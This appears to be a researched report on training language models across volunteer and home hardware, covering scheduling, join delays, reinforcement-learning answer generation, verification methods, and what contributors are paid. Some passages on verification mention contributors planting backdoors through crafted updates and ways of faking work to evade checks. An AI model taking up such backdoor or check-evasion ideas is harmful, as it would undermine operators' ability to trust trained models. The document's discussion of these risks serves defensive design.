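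In the public run, 40 volunteers trained sahajBERT, a Bengali language model, on 91 devices over eight days. Usually 15 to 35 devices were active, depending on the time of day, and the median device contributed about a day and a half of GPU time. Training was 1.8 times as fast as on eight V100s. sahajBERT classified news articles correctly 92.0% of the time, compared with 90.1% for XLM-R Large, a multilingual model with over 30 times as many parameters, trained on 500 data-centre GPUs. XLM-R Large was slightly better at recognising names.

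Diskin and colleagues added 16 rented T4s to this run and gave volunteers instructions for using free cloud services, so not all the hardware was home computers. The model had only 17 million parameters, about 1/500 as many as Pluralis-8B, and reused them in every layer. Each device still exchanged about 7 gigabytes an hour. DeDLOC averages gradients at every update, and home connections would be too slow for that with a model of billions of parameters.

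### Sending work to the machines that can do it

Agora's trainers, the programs that send passages through the pipeline, give faster nodes within each stage more work. For each node, a trainer keeps a running total of the expected processing time of the passages it has sent there. It sends the next passage to the node with the lowest total, then adds that passage's expected time to the total. If card A needs one second per passage and card B needs three, A receives three passages for every one that B gets.

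The trainer times the whole exchange, so a fast card on a slow connection counts as slow. In the public run, Nvidia's L40S cards completed 108 batches a minute. The RTX PRO 6000 cards completed 95, although their rated speed is 39% higher. The L40S cards tended to have shorter network delays.

A new node's speed is unknown when it joins. Node0, an earlier Pluralis run, put new nodes at the front of the queue to measure them quickly. According to Snewin in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, slow machines that kept joining and leaving then took work from the fast ones, and throughput fell. Moving new nodes to the back of the queue solved the problem.

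Trainers can balance work among the nodes within a stage but not between stages, so Pluralis assigned each newcomer to whichever stage needed capacity. Throughout the run, each of the five stages open to contributors held about a fifth of them. Pluralis also kept spare capacity in those stages so that departures would not slow the pipeline, which left their GPUs busy only about 46% of the time.

When a node leaves, its unfinished passages are easy to redo, because the trainer keeps the activations and can send them to another node. But if the node disappears between a passage's forward and backward passes, another copy of its stage computes a slightly wrong gradient, because the copies become different between averages. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, sending backward passes to randomly chosen copies raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps. Agora sends each backward pass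 to the node that ran the forward pass and uses another only if that node has gone.

Departures can also spoil the averaging. In Node0, every node added up one slice of the gradient for its whole group, so if one of three nodes left, a third of the gradient went unaveraged. Some nodes averaged with only 10% of their peers. In Agora, only Pluralis's own machines do the adding, four in each contributors' stage. They leave out any contributor whose data doesn't arrive in time, and a contributor that doesn't receive the average keeps its own values. This method copes well with unreliable contributors, but it needs an operator with reliable machines.

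Pluralis also kept out unsuitable machines by requiring contributors to have 80 gigabytes of main memory, a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, unmodified software, and a connection that other nodes could reach. Most home PCs have too little main memory to qualify. An admitted node shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds.

### How much disorder training tolerates

Avraham and colleagues tested unequal speeds on a 1-billion-parameter model with up to 16 copies of each stage. They slowed some connections until the fastest nodes processed about ten times as many passages as the slowest. Although nodes joined and left about 87 times each, the loss stayed close to that of a run with equal, permanent nodes.

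After 36 nodes with 80-millisecond delays joined the run, the loss fell more slowly for a while, then began falling at its earlier pace again. Some averaging rounds took as long as 277 seconds, and seven of the new nodes shut themselves down. All the nodes had identical L40S cards, so the experiment tested unequal amounts of work, but not the memory limits and software differences of a real mixture of home machines.

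A separate experiment kept speeds equal and made nodes fail to complete the averaging. Learning slowed sharply when fewer than about 85% of the copies took part, and recovered after the failing nodes had gone. With 16 copies, the threshold falls roughly between two and three missing. It is only approximate because it comes from a single run with a small model.

In a typical round of the public run, nearly all the data due for averaging reached Pluralis's machines. Around step 40,000, many contributors left at once and the loss rose briefly. It recovered within a few thousand steps, which is a day or more at about 50 seconds a step.

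### Seven hours to join

A new contributor starts with an out-of-date copy of its stage. Averaging that copy with the others would undo some of their progress, so Agora makes the contributor catch up in two phases.

1. For 400 steps, the node receives averages but does no training. At 5% of the parameters every 20 steps, it takes that long to refresh them all.
2. For another 100 steps, it processes real passages to rebuild its training algorithm's records of past gradients, but its copy still has no weight in the averages. The old records fade by 5% a step, which leaves 0.6% of them after 100 steps.

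Each step covers 8.4 million tokens, and the run processed about 170,000 tokens a second, so the 500 steps took about 6.9 hours (500 × 8.4 million / 170,000 = 24,700 seconds). That is about 9% of an 80-hour stay.

For a laptop that is idle eight hours a night, it is nearly the whole night. Agora would not have admitted a laptop, but if it had, about 1.1 hours would have been left for full participation. At the earlier estimate of at most $0.71 worth of H100 arithmetic a night, those hours are worth about 10 cents. Even that is an overestimate, because in that time the node would take part in about four averaging rounds, which cover only a fifth of its parameters. Its passes would still help the other stages learn, but its changes to the other four-fifths of its parameters would never reach another copy.

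The laptop also could not resume the next evening from where it had stopped. After 16 hours away it would be nearly 1,200 steps behind, and Agora makes any contributor more than three steps behind repeat the whole procedure.

A gaming PC with enough memory would lose just as much time. Its 4090 would run at full power for about 2.5 hours a night to do 1.1 hours of work that fully counts, which more than doubles the electricity per useful operation. To match a rented H100 on cost, it would need to reach about 16% of its spec-sheet speed, up from 7.5%.

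Some of the delay comes from a design choice. Pluralis's own nodes copied the current state directly from another node and usually skipped the catch-up. Contributors downloaded a saved copy, refreshed every 500 steps, which avoided extra traffic on Pluralis's machines. A contributor's stage has about 900 million parameters, or 11 gigabytes with the training algorithm's records. At the median contributor's 703 megabits per second, a direct copy would take about two minutes, just inside the three-step limit, if the sending machine could send that fast. At 200 megabits per second, it would take over seven minutes.

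Node0 had a faster way to join, in which newcomers copied the current state from another node and could start up to five rounds out of date. The nodes' copies drifted apart, partly because of stale newcomers and partly because of failed averaging, so Pluralis added regular averaging of some parameters to bring them back together. The loss still followed that of a centrally trained baseline, so quick entry may have done little harm, but Snewin doesn't measure the two causes separately.

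New devices can join Cleave even faster, because devices store no lasting part of the model and a new one can start at the next matrix multiplication. However, home connections are too slow for Cleave.

Luo and colleagues' server is more practical because a machine that drops out can download the latest model and usually resume within about 10 seconds. They tested models of up to 1 billion parameters on university GPUs. Downloading a model of that size, about 4 gigabytes, would take nearly three minutes at 200 megabits per second, so a home computer would lose only a few minutes a night to joining, plus any work it had not yet sent when its owner returned. However, each machine must hold the whole model, which limits a laptop with 10 gigabytes of free memory to about 600 million parameters. Every laptop would also train its own copy, and having many copies would make a large group learn less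 efficiently, though it would avoid losing hours to catching up.

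## Independent pieces of work and the cost of checking them

A gaming PC that is free for eight hours a night loses most of that time if it has to rejoin a shared model every evening. It loses almost none on work that comes in separate pieces and needs no contact with other machines until a piece is finished. Some parts of training come in such pieces, and on these a home machine can stay about as busy as one in a data centre. The main remaining loss is the work spent checking other machines' results, and v is the share of the work not spent on this checking. Checking a written answer strictly adds about 5% to the work, but an equally strict check on a gradient at least doubles it.

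### Many small models

The simplest case is training many unrelated networks, for example to compare hundreds of settings. MLC@Home, a BOINC project that researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County started in 2020, used volunteers' computers to train thousands of small networks so that people could study how trained weights reflect the training data.

An RTX 4090 running at 40% of its spec-sheet speed could train a model with 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens in about five hours, using $0.51 of electricity. An H100 at the same utilisation would take 50 minutes and cost $2.74 to rent. But at 20 tokens per parameter, compute grows with the square of the model's size. The same 4090 would need 63 nights to train a model with 1 billion parameters, so this approach suits only small models.

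### Writing answers for reinforcement learning

After a language model has learned from existing text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. Epoch AI explains that writing the attempts takes more GPU time than learning from them, because the model writes one token at a time and the GPU must reread the parameters from memory for each one.

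The attempts don't depend on each other, so many machines can write them separately. The asynchronous version of the method also lets them keep working while new parameters are on the way:

1. The operator's training cluster publishes the current parameters.
2. Each contributor downloads them and writes several answers to each problem it receives.
3. A program gives each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
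4. The contributor uploads the answers, and the operator checks that the right model wrote them.
5. The training cluster compares the answers to each problem. If one of four is right, the average score is 0.25, so training pushes the right answer up with a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one down with a weight of 0.25.
6. The cluster publishes the new parameters. Until they arrive, contributors go on writing answers with the old ones.

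The cluster therefore learns from answers from a slightly outdated model. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose scores rose as fast as in ordinary training when the answers were up to four updates old. Stale answers are less harmful than stale gradients because a correct answer from an old version of the model is still correct.

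### INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, used this method in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. It started from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. Anybody with suitable hardware could write answers, and Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. Prime Intellect's own cluster computed all the gradients.

Each round used 16 answers to each of 256 problems. The contributors did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the training cluster, or just over 80% of the total. The ratio was so high partly because the run dropped any problem whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong, since the model learns almost nothing from these, and requested more answers until it had a full batch.

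The contributors needed fast downloads because each update was 62 gigabytes. An update took 14 minutes on average to reach them, at about 590 megabits per second. In the main run, enough checked answers for the next batch were ready about 29 minutes after each broadcast, and the cluster trained for 21 minutes per round. The training GPUs were rarely idle because broadcasting updates, writing answers and training overlapped.

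Downloading each update over a home connection of 200 megabits per second would take 41 minutes, so the machine would have to skip about every other version. The parameters alone would fill the memory of three 4090s. At Amazon's price of 5 cents per gigabyte, sending one update to one contributor would cost $3.10, while a PC with four 4090s uses about $0.20 of electricity in half an hour. Uploads are not a problem, because an answer of 10,000 tokens takes well under a megabyte.

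The trained model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 set and from 64.8% to 64.9% on the 2025 set. Its score for following instructions fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive reinforcement learning QwQ-32B had already had. The run is good evidence that the system works, but weak evidence about how much a model can learn this way.

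The operator still has to pay for the training cluster. If contributed computation cost a fifth as much as rented computation, the whole run would cost about 35% as much as a fully rented one. Even if contributions were free, it would cost 18% as much.

### SYNTHETIC-2

Answers can also serve as training data for other models, in which case contributors download the parameters only once. In June 2025, Prime Intellect asked contributors for computers to generate worked solutions to mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs produced 4 million solutions in three days.

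Most of the computing power came from data-centre hardware. The contributed hardware included 49 servers with eight H200s each and 43 with eight H100s, a total of 736 GPUs. Even if the other 517 GPUs had all been 4090s, they would have supplied only about a tenth of the combined spec-sheet speed. People could also rent GPUs from Prime Intellect and contribute those, as Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) describes, so some of the hardware was not idle equipment.

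For models too large for one machine, Prime Intellect grouped nearby GPUs of similar speed into pipelines. Generating answers this way needs far less bandwidth than pipelined training, because the GPUs send activations for only one new token at a time for each answer, and there is no backward pass.

Home cards keep most of their price advantage on independent pieces of work. Based on io.net's test of running trained models, in an hour one 4090 does work that would cost $0.50 to $0.63 on a rented H100, and uses $0.10 of electricity. The comparison applies to models small enough to run on one PC, because splitting a model between homes delays every token.

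### Why INTELLECT-3 stayed in one place

Prime Intellect said in both SYNTHETIC-2 announcements that its next reinforcement-learning run would be distributed. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a run on up to 512 H200s, which Epoch AI says was centralised. The design suggests several practical reasons for the change.

INTELLECT-3 has 106 billion parameters, or 212 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Sending each update at the speed of INTELLECT-2's broadcasts would take 48 minutes. A contributor would also need nine 4090s just to hold the model. The system switches to new parameters in the middle of an answer, as soon as the training cluster has them, and discards answers that span too many versions. Senghaas and colleagues found this critical for efficient training on long answers, but frequent switching works much better over a data-centre network.

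INTELLECT-3 also trained on different tasks, in which the model uses tools over several turns, and Prime Intellect built a separate service to run model-written code safely. INTELLECT-2 had run such code on contributors' machines, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that harder coding tasks would need stronger isolation.

There was also little to gain from recruiting strangers, because renting 512 H200s at $4 an hour each costs about $2,050 an hour, which a funded company can afford for a run of this kind. None of this rules out a distributed run, but larger models and more complex tasks quickly reduce the advantages of contributed machines, even for work that splits up easily.

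### Why honest machines disagree

Payment gives contributors a reason to skimp. Someone paid per answer could run a smaller model, use fewer bits per number, or stop each answer early, and someone training a model could skip steps. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Gensyn, also points out that a malicious trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

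Two honest machines given the same job often get slightly different results, so comparing their results is not a reliable way to catch cheating. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds them from right to left, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

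A GPU adds thousands of products to compute each number in the result of a matrix multiplication. Different chips divide these sums differently among their cores, so their results can differ. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists software versions and the number of GPUs as further causes. The differences are tiny at first, but if one changes a single token, the rest of the answer can be completely different.

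Small differences between machines' results also rule out exchanging hashes, the most efficient way to compare large files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one bit of the file changes the whole fingerprint. BOINC can avoid the problem by sending both copies of a job to machines of the same type. Other systems either tolerate small differences or make every chip add numbers in the same order.

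### Repeating all the work, or some of it

If checking adds a fraction c to the useful work, then v = 1 / (1 + c), which is 1/2 when every job is done twice and 1/3 when it is done three times. Repeating a job also fails to catch cheating if both machines belong to the same cheat and return the same wrong result.

BOINC can reduce the cost by repeating fewer jobs for machines with a long record of correct results. An operator can also check a random sample of jobs. Repeating one job in ten gives a v of 0.91, and the threat of a penalty discourages faking. Suppose a contributor earns $0.10 per job, saves $0.08 by faking it, and would lose the payment and a $5 deposit if caught. Faking then loses money on average once the operator checks more than 1.6% of jobs. If the operator checks 5%, the chance of faking 100 jobs without being caught is about 0.6%.

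This reasoning holds only if contributors stand to lose a deposit or something else of value, because otherwise a cheat can return under another name. INTELLECT-2 used both penalties and sampling. Prime Intellect's machines checked random subsets of the answers, usually within a minute, and removed contributors whose files failed the check.

### Proofs from a model's activations

TOPLOC, Prime Intellect's method for checking a language model's answers, takes much less computing time than repeating the work. As the contributor's machine generates an answer, it encodes the 128 largest values from the model's final activations in 258 bytes, once every 32 tokens. It uses the largest values because rounding errors affect them least.

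The operator then feeds the finished answer through the same model and compares its own activations with the record. This takes about as much arithmetic as writing the answer, but the GPU can process all the tokens at once instead of rereading the parameters for each one. Prime Intellect reports that checking was typically 25 times cheaper than repeating the work during SYNTHETIC-2. Recording the activations slowed INTELLECT-2's contributors by about 1%. Together, recording and checking add about 5% to the cost of the work, so v is about 0.95 even if the operator checks every answer.

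The comparison allows for rounding differences. In tests by Ong and colleagues, the check counted how many of the 128 numbers had a different exponent, the part that sets a number's rough size, and rejected any answer with more than 38 mismatches. Honest machines produced at most 28, even when A100s checked 4090s or the reverse. Secretly adding an instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using the wrong model produced at least 125.

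The method made no mistakes in those tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at the same error figures. SYNTHETIC-2 was a better test of how often the method wrongly flags honest people, which it did 37 times in 4 million answers. That figure doesn't show how many cheats the method missed.

The most tempting way to cheat is to run the model in 8-bit numbers, which roughly halves the memory needed. The margin for detecting this was small. The original method also missed contributors who generated an answer with a small model and then ran the large one over it once to get the right activations. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked how likely the large model was to have chosen those tokens. For SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect made the random choice of each token reproducible, so the checker could estimate what honest sampling would have produced.

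Contributors also could not choose their problems, which stopped them from picking easy ones. The software derived each contributor's problems from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of files the contributor had already submitted, and the operator could repeat that calculation.

The operator may pay more per operation than the contributor does. If checking takes 4% of the GPU time but runs on rented hardware at five times the price, it adds 20% to the cost of the contributed work. Checking only one answer in ten reduces the added cost to 2%.

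### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Gradients have no such shortcut, because checking one in full means computing it again. Verde, Gensyn's system, has at least two contributors do each job but keeps the operator's work very small. Suppose two contributors each train a model for 8,000 steps and end up with different parameters.

1. Each sends hashes of 20 saved copies of the model, one for every 400 steps. The operator finds the first pair that differ.
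2. Both contributors repeat those 400 steps, saving a copy every 20 steps, and the operator again finds the first difference.
3. They repeat those 20 steps, saving every step, which identifies the step where the results first diverged.
4. For that step, each sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a single matrix multiplication.
5. The operator recomputes the first operation with a disputed output and rejects the contributor who got it wrong.

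The contributors repeat about 5% of the run, and only if they disagree. The operator needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources it takes to run the model. The result is correct if at least one contributor is honest.

Comparing hashes works only if honest machines produce identical results, down to the last bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip add numbers in the same order. With it, training a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4. If every job is also done twice, v is 1 / (2 × 1.67), or 0.30, on the A100 and 0.11 on the T4.

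A gaming card would probably do worse than the A100 figure suggests. The software supports only 32-bit arithmetic, and a 4090 multiplies matrices half as fast in that format as in BF16. Matrix multiplication on an RTX 3090 was also 60 to 70% slower when the order of operations was fixed. If the 4090 slowed down as much, v would be about 0.15, and an idle card would need to keep half its spec-sheet speed after all other losses to match a rented H100 on cost.

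Checking only a sample helps less with training jobs than with answers. An operator could have a second contributor repeat only one job in ten, but every job would still need to run in the slow mode, because any job might be checked. On the A100, that raises v to 0.54. The software also works only when each contributor trains on a single GPU, so it can't yet check a model that spans several homes.

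Cryptographic proofs allow work to be checked without a second contributor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes how a machine can prove mathematically that it ran a given program, but Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. One such system would need about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. Trusted hardware, which runs programs in a sealed part of the chip, needs much less extra computation. Nvidia offers it on the H100 but not on gaming cards.

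### Scoring an update by its effect

Covenant-72B used a looser check that needed much less computation. Its scoring system, Gauntlet, tests whether a submitted update improves the model, not whether the participant did the work as instructed. A validator, a machine that does the checking, measures the loss on a small batch of text, applies the update and measures the loss again.

The check measures how much an update lowers the loss on the text assigned to the participant and on other text. An honest update should lower it more on the text it was computed from. If the loss falls by 0.010 on the assigned text and 0.006 on the other text, the update passes. If the numbers are the other way round, the participant gets a negative score. Lidin and colleagues also scaled each update by the median size of all the updates, so that one huge update couldn't dominate the average.

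Scoring takes little arithmetic. If the validator uses 64 passages of each kind, before and after the update, it runs 256 forward passes, each about a third of the work of training on a passage. A Covenant-72B participant trained on 5,760 passages per round, so checking would add about 1.5% to the arithmetic.

Discarding updates can waste more computation than checking them uses. The earlier run described in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) used only the 15 best-scoring updates in each of 20,000 rounds. If 20 participants submitted updates, a quarter of the work was wasted and v was about 0.74.

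That run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters, and its loss fell faster in the first half than in an ordinary run with 15 nodes. This is probably because participants competing for a high score processed more text than the baseline did, or tuned their settings. Nobody controlled how many tokens participants used, so the comparison doesn't measure efficiency.

Individual scores were noisy, but the ranking was consistent enough over several rounds to separate good participants from bad ones. A carefully made harmful update is harder to catch because it can lower the loss on ordinary text and still plant a backdoor.

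### Controlling who takes part

Agora, the system that trained Pluralis-8B, mostly checks the machines rather than their work. A central service tests each newcomer's hardware and software, then issues a temporary signed pass. Other nodes can verify the pass themselves, and Pluralis can expel a contributor by refusing to renew it. Only Pluralis's machines average the parameters and compute the loss, so a contributor can't alter the final average directly or fake the reported progress.

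These checks take almost no computing, so v is close to 1, apart from the cost of the operator's machines. But they rely on the software test, which someone with full control of a PC may be able to defeat. Each contributor's parameters are weighted in the average by the number of passages it has processed. Its own software keeps that count, so a dishonest contributor who got past the software test could inflate it. Avraham and colleagues show that the training copes with machines that fail or leave, but this doesn't show that it would cope with deliberate sabotage.

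### Answers compared with gradients

Allen and colleagues conclude that decentralised AI projects have mostly shown that their methods work, but that they need more rigorous cost comparisons with centralised projects. The values of v below come from the overheads above and the stated assumptions.

| Method | What it checks | v |
|---|---|---|
| Every job twice | Answers or gradients | 0.50 |
| One job in ten repeated | Answers or gradients, if the results are comparable | 0.91 |
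| TOPLOC on every answer | Answers | 0.95 |
| Verde on an A100 | Gradients | 0.30 |
| Verde on a gaming card (estimate) | Gradients | 0.15 |
| Loss scoring, using 15 updates of 20 | Gradients | 0.74 |
| Agora's admission control | Machines | about 1 |

A check on answers can be fairly strict while using little computing. For gradients, an operator has to choose between a strict check that wastes most of the computing and a lighter one that a skilled attacker might pass. Raising v from 0.5 to 0.95 would cut the hypothetical home card's cost from $2.78 to $1.46, close to the data centre's.

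A mistake in checking also does less damage when contributors send answers rather than updates to the model. In INTELLECT-2, a bad answer was one of 4,096 in a round, and the contributor who sent it did not change the parameters directly. Covenant-72B averaged updates from about 17 participants at a time, so a bad update that passed the checks made up about 6% of that round's change to the model.

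## What contributors are paid and how much hardware would join

The comparison between an idle gaming card and a rented H100 assumed that the card's owner wants only to have electricity costs covered. But in 2026 several companies pay for time on idle Macs and gaming PCs, mostly to run models that are already trained, so a training network has to offer owners something at least as good to use the same machines.

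### When lending a machine pays

An owner comes out ahead by joining a network if both of these conditions hold:

1. pay > electricity + wear + trouble
2. pay − (electricity + wear + trouble) ≥ what the machine's best other use would leave

The trouble for a contributor includes the time spent installing and updating software, the noise and heat, and the risk that a stranger's program reads private files. If the best other use of the computer involves the same electricity, wear and trouble, these cancel out, and the network only has to match what that use pays.

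Suppose an RTX 4090 PC is free for eight hours a night. Its electricity costs $0.10 an hour. Wear costs at most $0.05 an hour, which is the PC's price spread over five years of continuous running. An owner who spends an hour a month on the software, and values that hour at $15, needs another $0.06 for each of the 240 hours the PC runs that month. To meet the first condition, pay must therefore be about $0.16 to $0.22 an hour. Contributors can also be rewarded with a cryptocurrency token, a share in the finished model or the satisfaction of helping.

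### Idle Macs on Darkbloom

In May 2026 Eigen Labs opened a public test of Darkbloom, a network that runs openly available models on idle Macs for paying customers. Macs suit this work because the processor and the graphics cores share one pool of memory, so a Mac with 48 gigabytes can hold a larger model than a 4090. According to Darkbloom's *Cost-Efficient Private AI Inference on Verified Macs*, the average machine is idle for 18 hours a day. Customers pay about half the usual price for comparable models, and the Macs' owners keep all of that money during the test.

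The first Mac owners on Darkbloom earned very little. Christopher (2026), in *Eigen's Darkbloom Turns Idle Macs Into a Private AI Network*, reports that the network's calculator estimated $280 to $600 a month for his own Mac, but the highest earner over the previous 30 days had made about $6. Electricity would have taken about $2.50 of that. Earnings were low because the network had too little work. It had processed about 600 million tokens in a month, with up to 250 Macs online at once. Those tokens were worth about $99, or 40 cents per Mac, at $0.165 per million, the output price of the more expensive of the two models on Darkbloom's home page.

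*On a testé Darkbloom* (Moussie, 2026) reports that just over 1,000 Macs had joined by September. Eigen Labs was then advertising $34.15 a month for a Mac mini with 48 gigabytes of memory that gave a fifth of its power, day and night, to one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Darkbloom's *The compute grid powered by people* lists that model at $0.75 per million output tokens. To earn the full $34.15 from output tokens alone, the Mac would have to sell 46 million a month, or about 18 a second without a break.

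At the end of October, Tom's Hardware's *Firm that lets you rent out your idle Mac for AI inference* reported that earnings had dropped to $1.23 a day. If that figure is for one Mac, it comes to about $37 a month. A Mac drawing 50 watts uses $0.22 of electricity a day, so the owner of an idle one would keep about $1 a day. Somebody who bought a $2,000 Mac for the purpose would lose about 9 cents a day, because the purchase price, spread over five years, comes to $1.10 a day.

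Contributors' pay depends on what data centres charge, and those prices are falling fast. Tom's Hardware gives the price of Anthropic's models as $2.65 per million tokens in May and $0.62 in October. A researcher at Eigen Labs said that the output of Nvidia clusters had risen about twentyfold during the year, and that their owners could cut prices by 90% and still make a good profit. Fortune (2026) describes tokens as starting to sell as a commodity, like salt or wheat. Another 77% drop would cut a Mac's pay from $1.23 to $0.28 a day without lowering its electricity bill, leaving 6 or 7 cents a day after electricity.

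Eigen Labs now pays Mac owners a base reward for staying online, even if no customer uses their machines. Darkbloom's *Earnings Calculator* lists rewards from $10 a month for a Mac with 24 gigabytes of memory to $40 for one with 512. A 48-gigabyte Mac gets $16 a month, or $0.53 a day. The money comes out of a fixed monthly budget, so a Mac owner's income is no longer a reliable guide to what the work is worth.

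### Gaming PCs and rental markets

Two start-ups, Far Labs in Abu Dhabi and Evolving Edge in Austin, want to run AI models on people's gaming PCs, as Darkbloom does on Macs. Both concentrate on small open models, and neither offers training. According to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, Far Labs splits a model between several machines and combines their partial outputs, while Evolving Edge hands out jobs using software common in data centres. Europa Press' *El 'Airbnb' de la inferencia* (2026) says that delays between distant machines make training unworkable. That is an overstatement, as Pluralis-8B shows, but the delays are a reasonable explanation for why a start-up would begin with running models.

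Far Labs estimated earnings of $4.41 a month and advertises a 233% return on the cost of electricity. These figures imply an electricity bill of $1.30 to $1.90 a month, depending on whether the return is calculated before or after subtracting that bill. A 4090 PC would use that much electricity in 13 to 19 hours, so Far Labs seems to have assumed either a much smaller machine or about half an hour of work a day. At $3 a month after electricity, an owner would need five months to earn back an hour of set-up valued at $15.

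Rental marketplaces pay much more. Their customers hire a whole card by the hour and can use it for anything, including training a small model. Miningboard's *How Much Can You Earn Renting Your GPU to AI?* (2026) gives rates of $0.20 to $0.80 an hour for consumer cards, before the marketplace takes its 7 to 20%. The marketplace Vast.ai puts the earnings from a 5090 at $0.30 to $0.60 an hour (Team Vast, *How Much Money Can You Earn Renting Out Your GPU on Vast.ai?*, 2026), though it has an interest in attracting owners.

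Miningboard's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090* lists rents on several marketplaces. The table shows three of them, with the last two columns recalculated at the household electricity price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity costs $2.43 a day at that price, compared with the $0.91 Miningboard uses.

| Marketplace | Rent per hour | Owner's share per day | After electricity | After electricity and wear |
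|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorDock | $0.350 | $6.72 | $4.29 | $3.03 |
| io.net | $0.300 | $5.76 | $3.33 | $2.07 |
| Clore.ai | $0.139 | $2.83 | $0.40 | −$0.86 |

These figures assume that somebody rents the card 24 hours a day, which is optimistic for a home PC. An owner on io.net gets $0.24 for each hour the card is in use. Miningboard estimates that mining cryptocurrency, the traditional alternative, earns $3.10 a day, less than half of what it calculates for the best rental.

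### Bidding for the same machines

A training network has to compete with these offers, but it gets less out of each home machine. Suppose it turns 10% of a 4090's spec-sheet speed into useful training, while a rented H100 reaches 40%. An hour on the 4090 then replaces about 4% of an hour on the H100, which is worth $0.14 at a rent of $3.25 an hour. An operator paying more than that for the 4090 would do better to rent the H100. By io.net's measurements, the same 4090 running trained models does work worth $0.50 to $0.63 an hour, so a company selling that work can afford to pay about four times as much.

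To match io.net's $0.24 an hour, a training network would have to keep about 18% of the card's spec-sheet speed, compared with 7.5% if the owner accepts only enough to cover electricity. To match Vast.ai's rates for a 5090, it would have to keep 17 to 35%.

Macs are a worse prospect. They have plenty of memory for running models but are slow at the matrix arithmetic that training needs. Darkbloom's $1.23 a day is about 5 cents an hour. The graphics cores in a laptop like the one in the earlier price table reach perhaps 7 TFLOP/s, and the same raw speed costs about 2 cents an hour on a rented H100. A training network would therefore have to pay more than double the H100 price to attract Mac owners away from Darkbloom, even before any losses.

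A training project could instead buy the hours that no customer wants, for a little more than the price of the electricity. There may be many such hours, judging by how little work Darkbloom had for its first Macs. But the owner would switch to a paying customer whenever one appeared, and rejoining Pluralis's run took nearly seven hours. These cheap hours therefore suit independent jobs, such as generating answers for reinforcement learning, far better than training a shared model.

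Falling prices don't help a training network much either. They reduce what its rivals can pay, but they also reduce the rent of an H100. A 4090 running at 10% of its spec-sheet speed covers its electricity only while an H100 rents for more than about $2.43 an hour. Fortune reports a Morgan Stanley warning about bonds, worth as much as $300 billion, that finance data centres whose builders borrowed before they had tenants. If those companies cut rents to fill their buildings, the 4090's margin over its electricity cost could disappear.

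Microsoft may also want these machines for training. A patent published in November 2026 describes a system that could reward PC owners for lending idle graphics cards to train AI, with Microsoft possibly acting as a middleman for other companies (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026)). The patent sets out no payment scheme, and companies patent many things they never build. But Windows already runs on most gaming PCs, so Microsoft could reduce the trouble of joining to a single switch in the settings. That would remove perhaps 6 cents an hour from the owner's side of the first condition, but it wouldn't change the cost of electricity or the other offers.

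### Paying in new tokens

A network can pay contributors more than their work earns if it creates the money itself. Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network, continually issues new tokens and divides them among projects that compete for them. One of these projects, Templar, trained Covenant-72B and rewards its participants with tokens. The model had no customers during training, so the tokens' value depended on people willing to buy or hold them.

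Suppose a network has 1 million tokens, each worth $10, and gives contributors 20,000 new ones. If the network as a whole is still worth $10 million, each token is now worth about $9.80. The contributors have received about $196,000, and the earlier holders have lost the same amount. The operator's accounts can therefore show almost no cost for the training run, even though token holders paid for all of it.

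Token holders may accept this for years if they expect the network to become valuable, as shareholders accept losses at a young company. So a token can be a sensible way to finance a run. But the run's price is then no evidence that contributed hardware is cheap, because contributors might have joined only for pay well above the value of their work. A cost comparison has to count tokens at the price contributors could sell them for.

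Tokens can also attract hardware that does nothing useful. Pearl, a network that promised to turn cryptocurrency mining into AI work, had the equivalent of 320,000 graphics cards doing pointless calculations, according to a preliminary study that Europa Press cites. This is the best evidence that people supply more hardware when they are paid, and equally good evidence that a badly designed reward pays for useless work. Christopher makes the milder point that token payments can manufacture early activity that rarely lasts, and he counts their absence in Darkbloom's favour.

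### A share in the model

Pluralis wants to give contributors a stake in the models they train. This requires a model that nobody can easily copy, since a company that publishes the parameters cannot easily charge for using them. Splitting the model into stages helps prevent copying. Pluralis kept the first and last stages of Pluralis-8B, so contributors could not have run the model even if they had pooled all the middle ones. Customers would have to use the model through the network, and contributors could receive part of the revenue.

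The value of such a share is uncertain. A contributor who lends a 4090 for 80 hours, the average stay in Pluralis's run, gives up about $19 that io.net would have paid. If the model has a one in ten chance of earning money, the share has to be worth about $190 when it does for the contributor to break even on average. The chance may be lower than that, because a model with 8 billion parameters competes with free ones of a similar size. The contributor also has to trust the company that holds the two missing stages to keep the model running and share the income.

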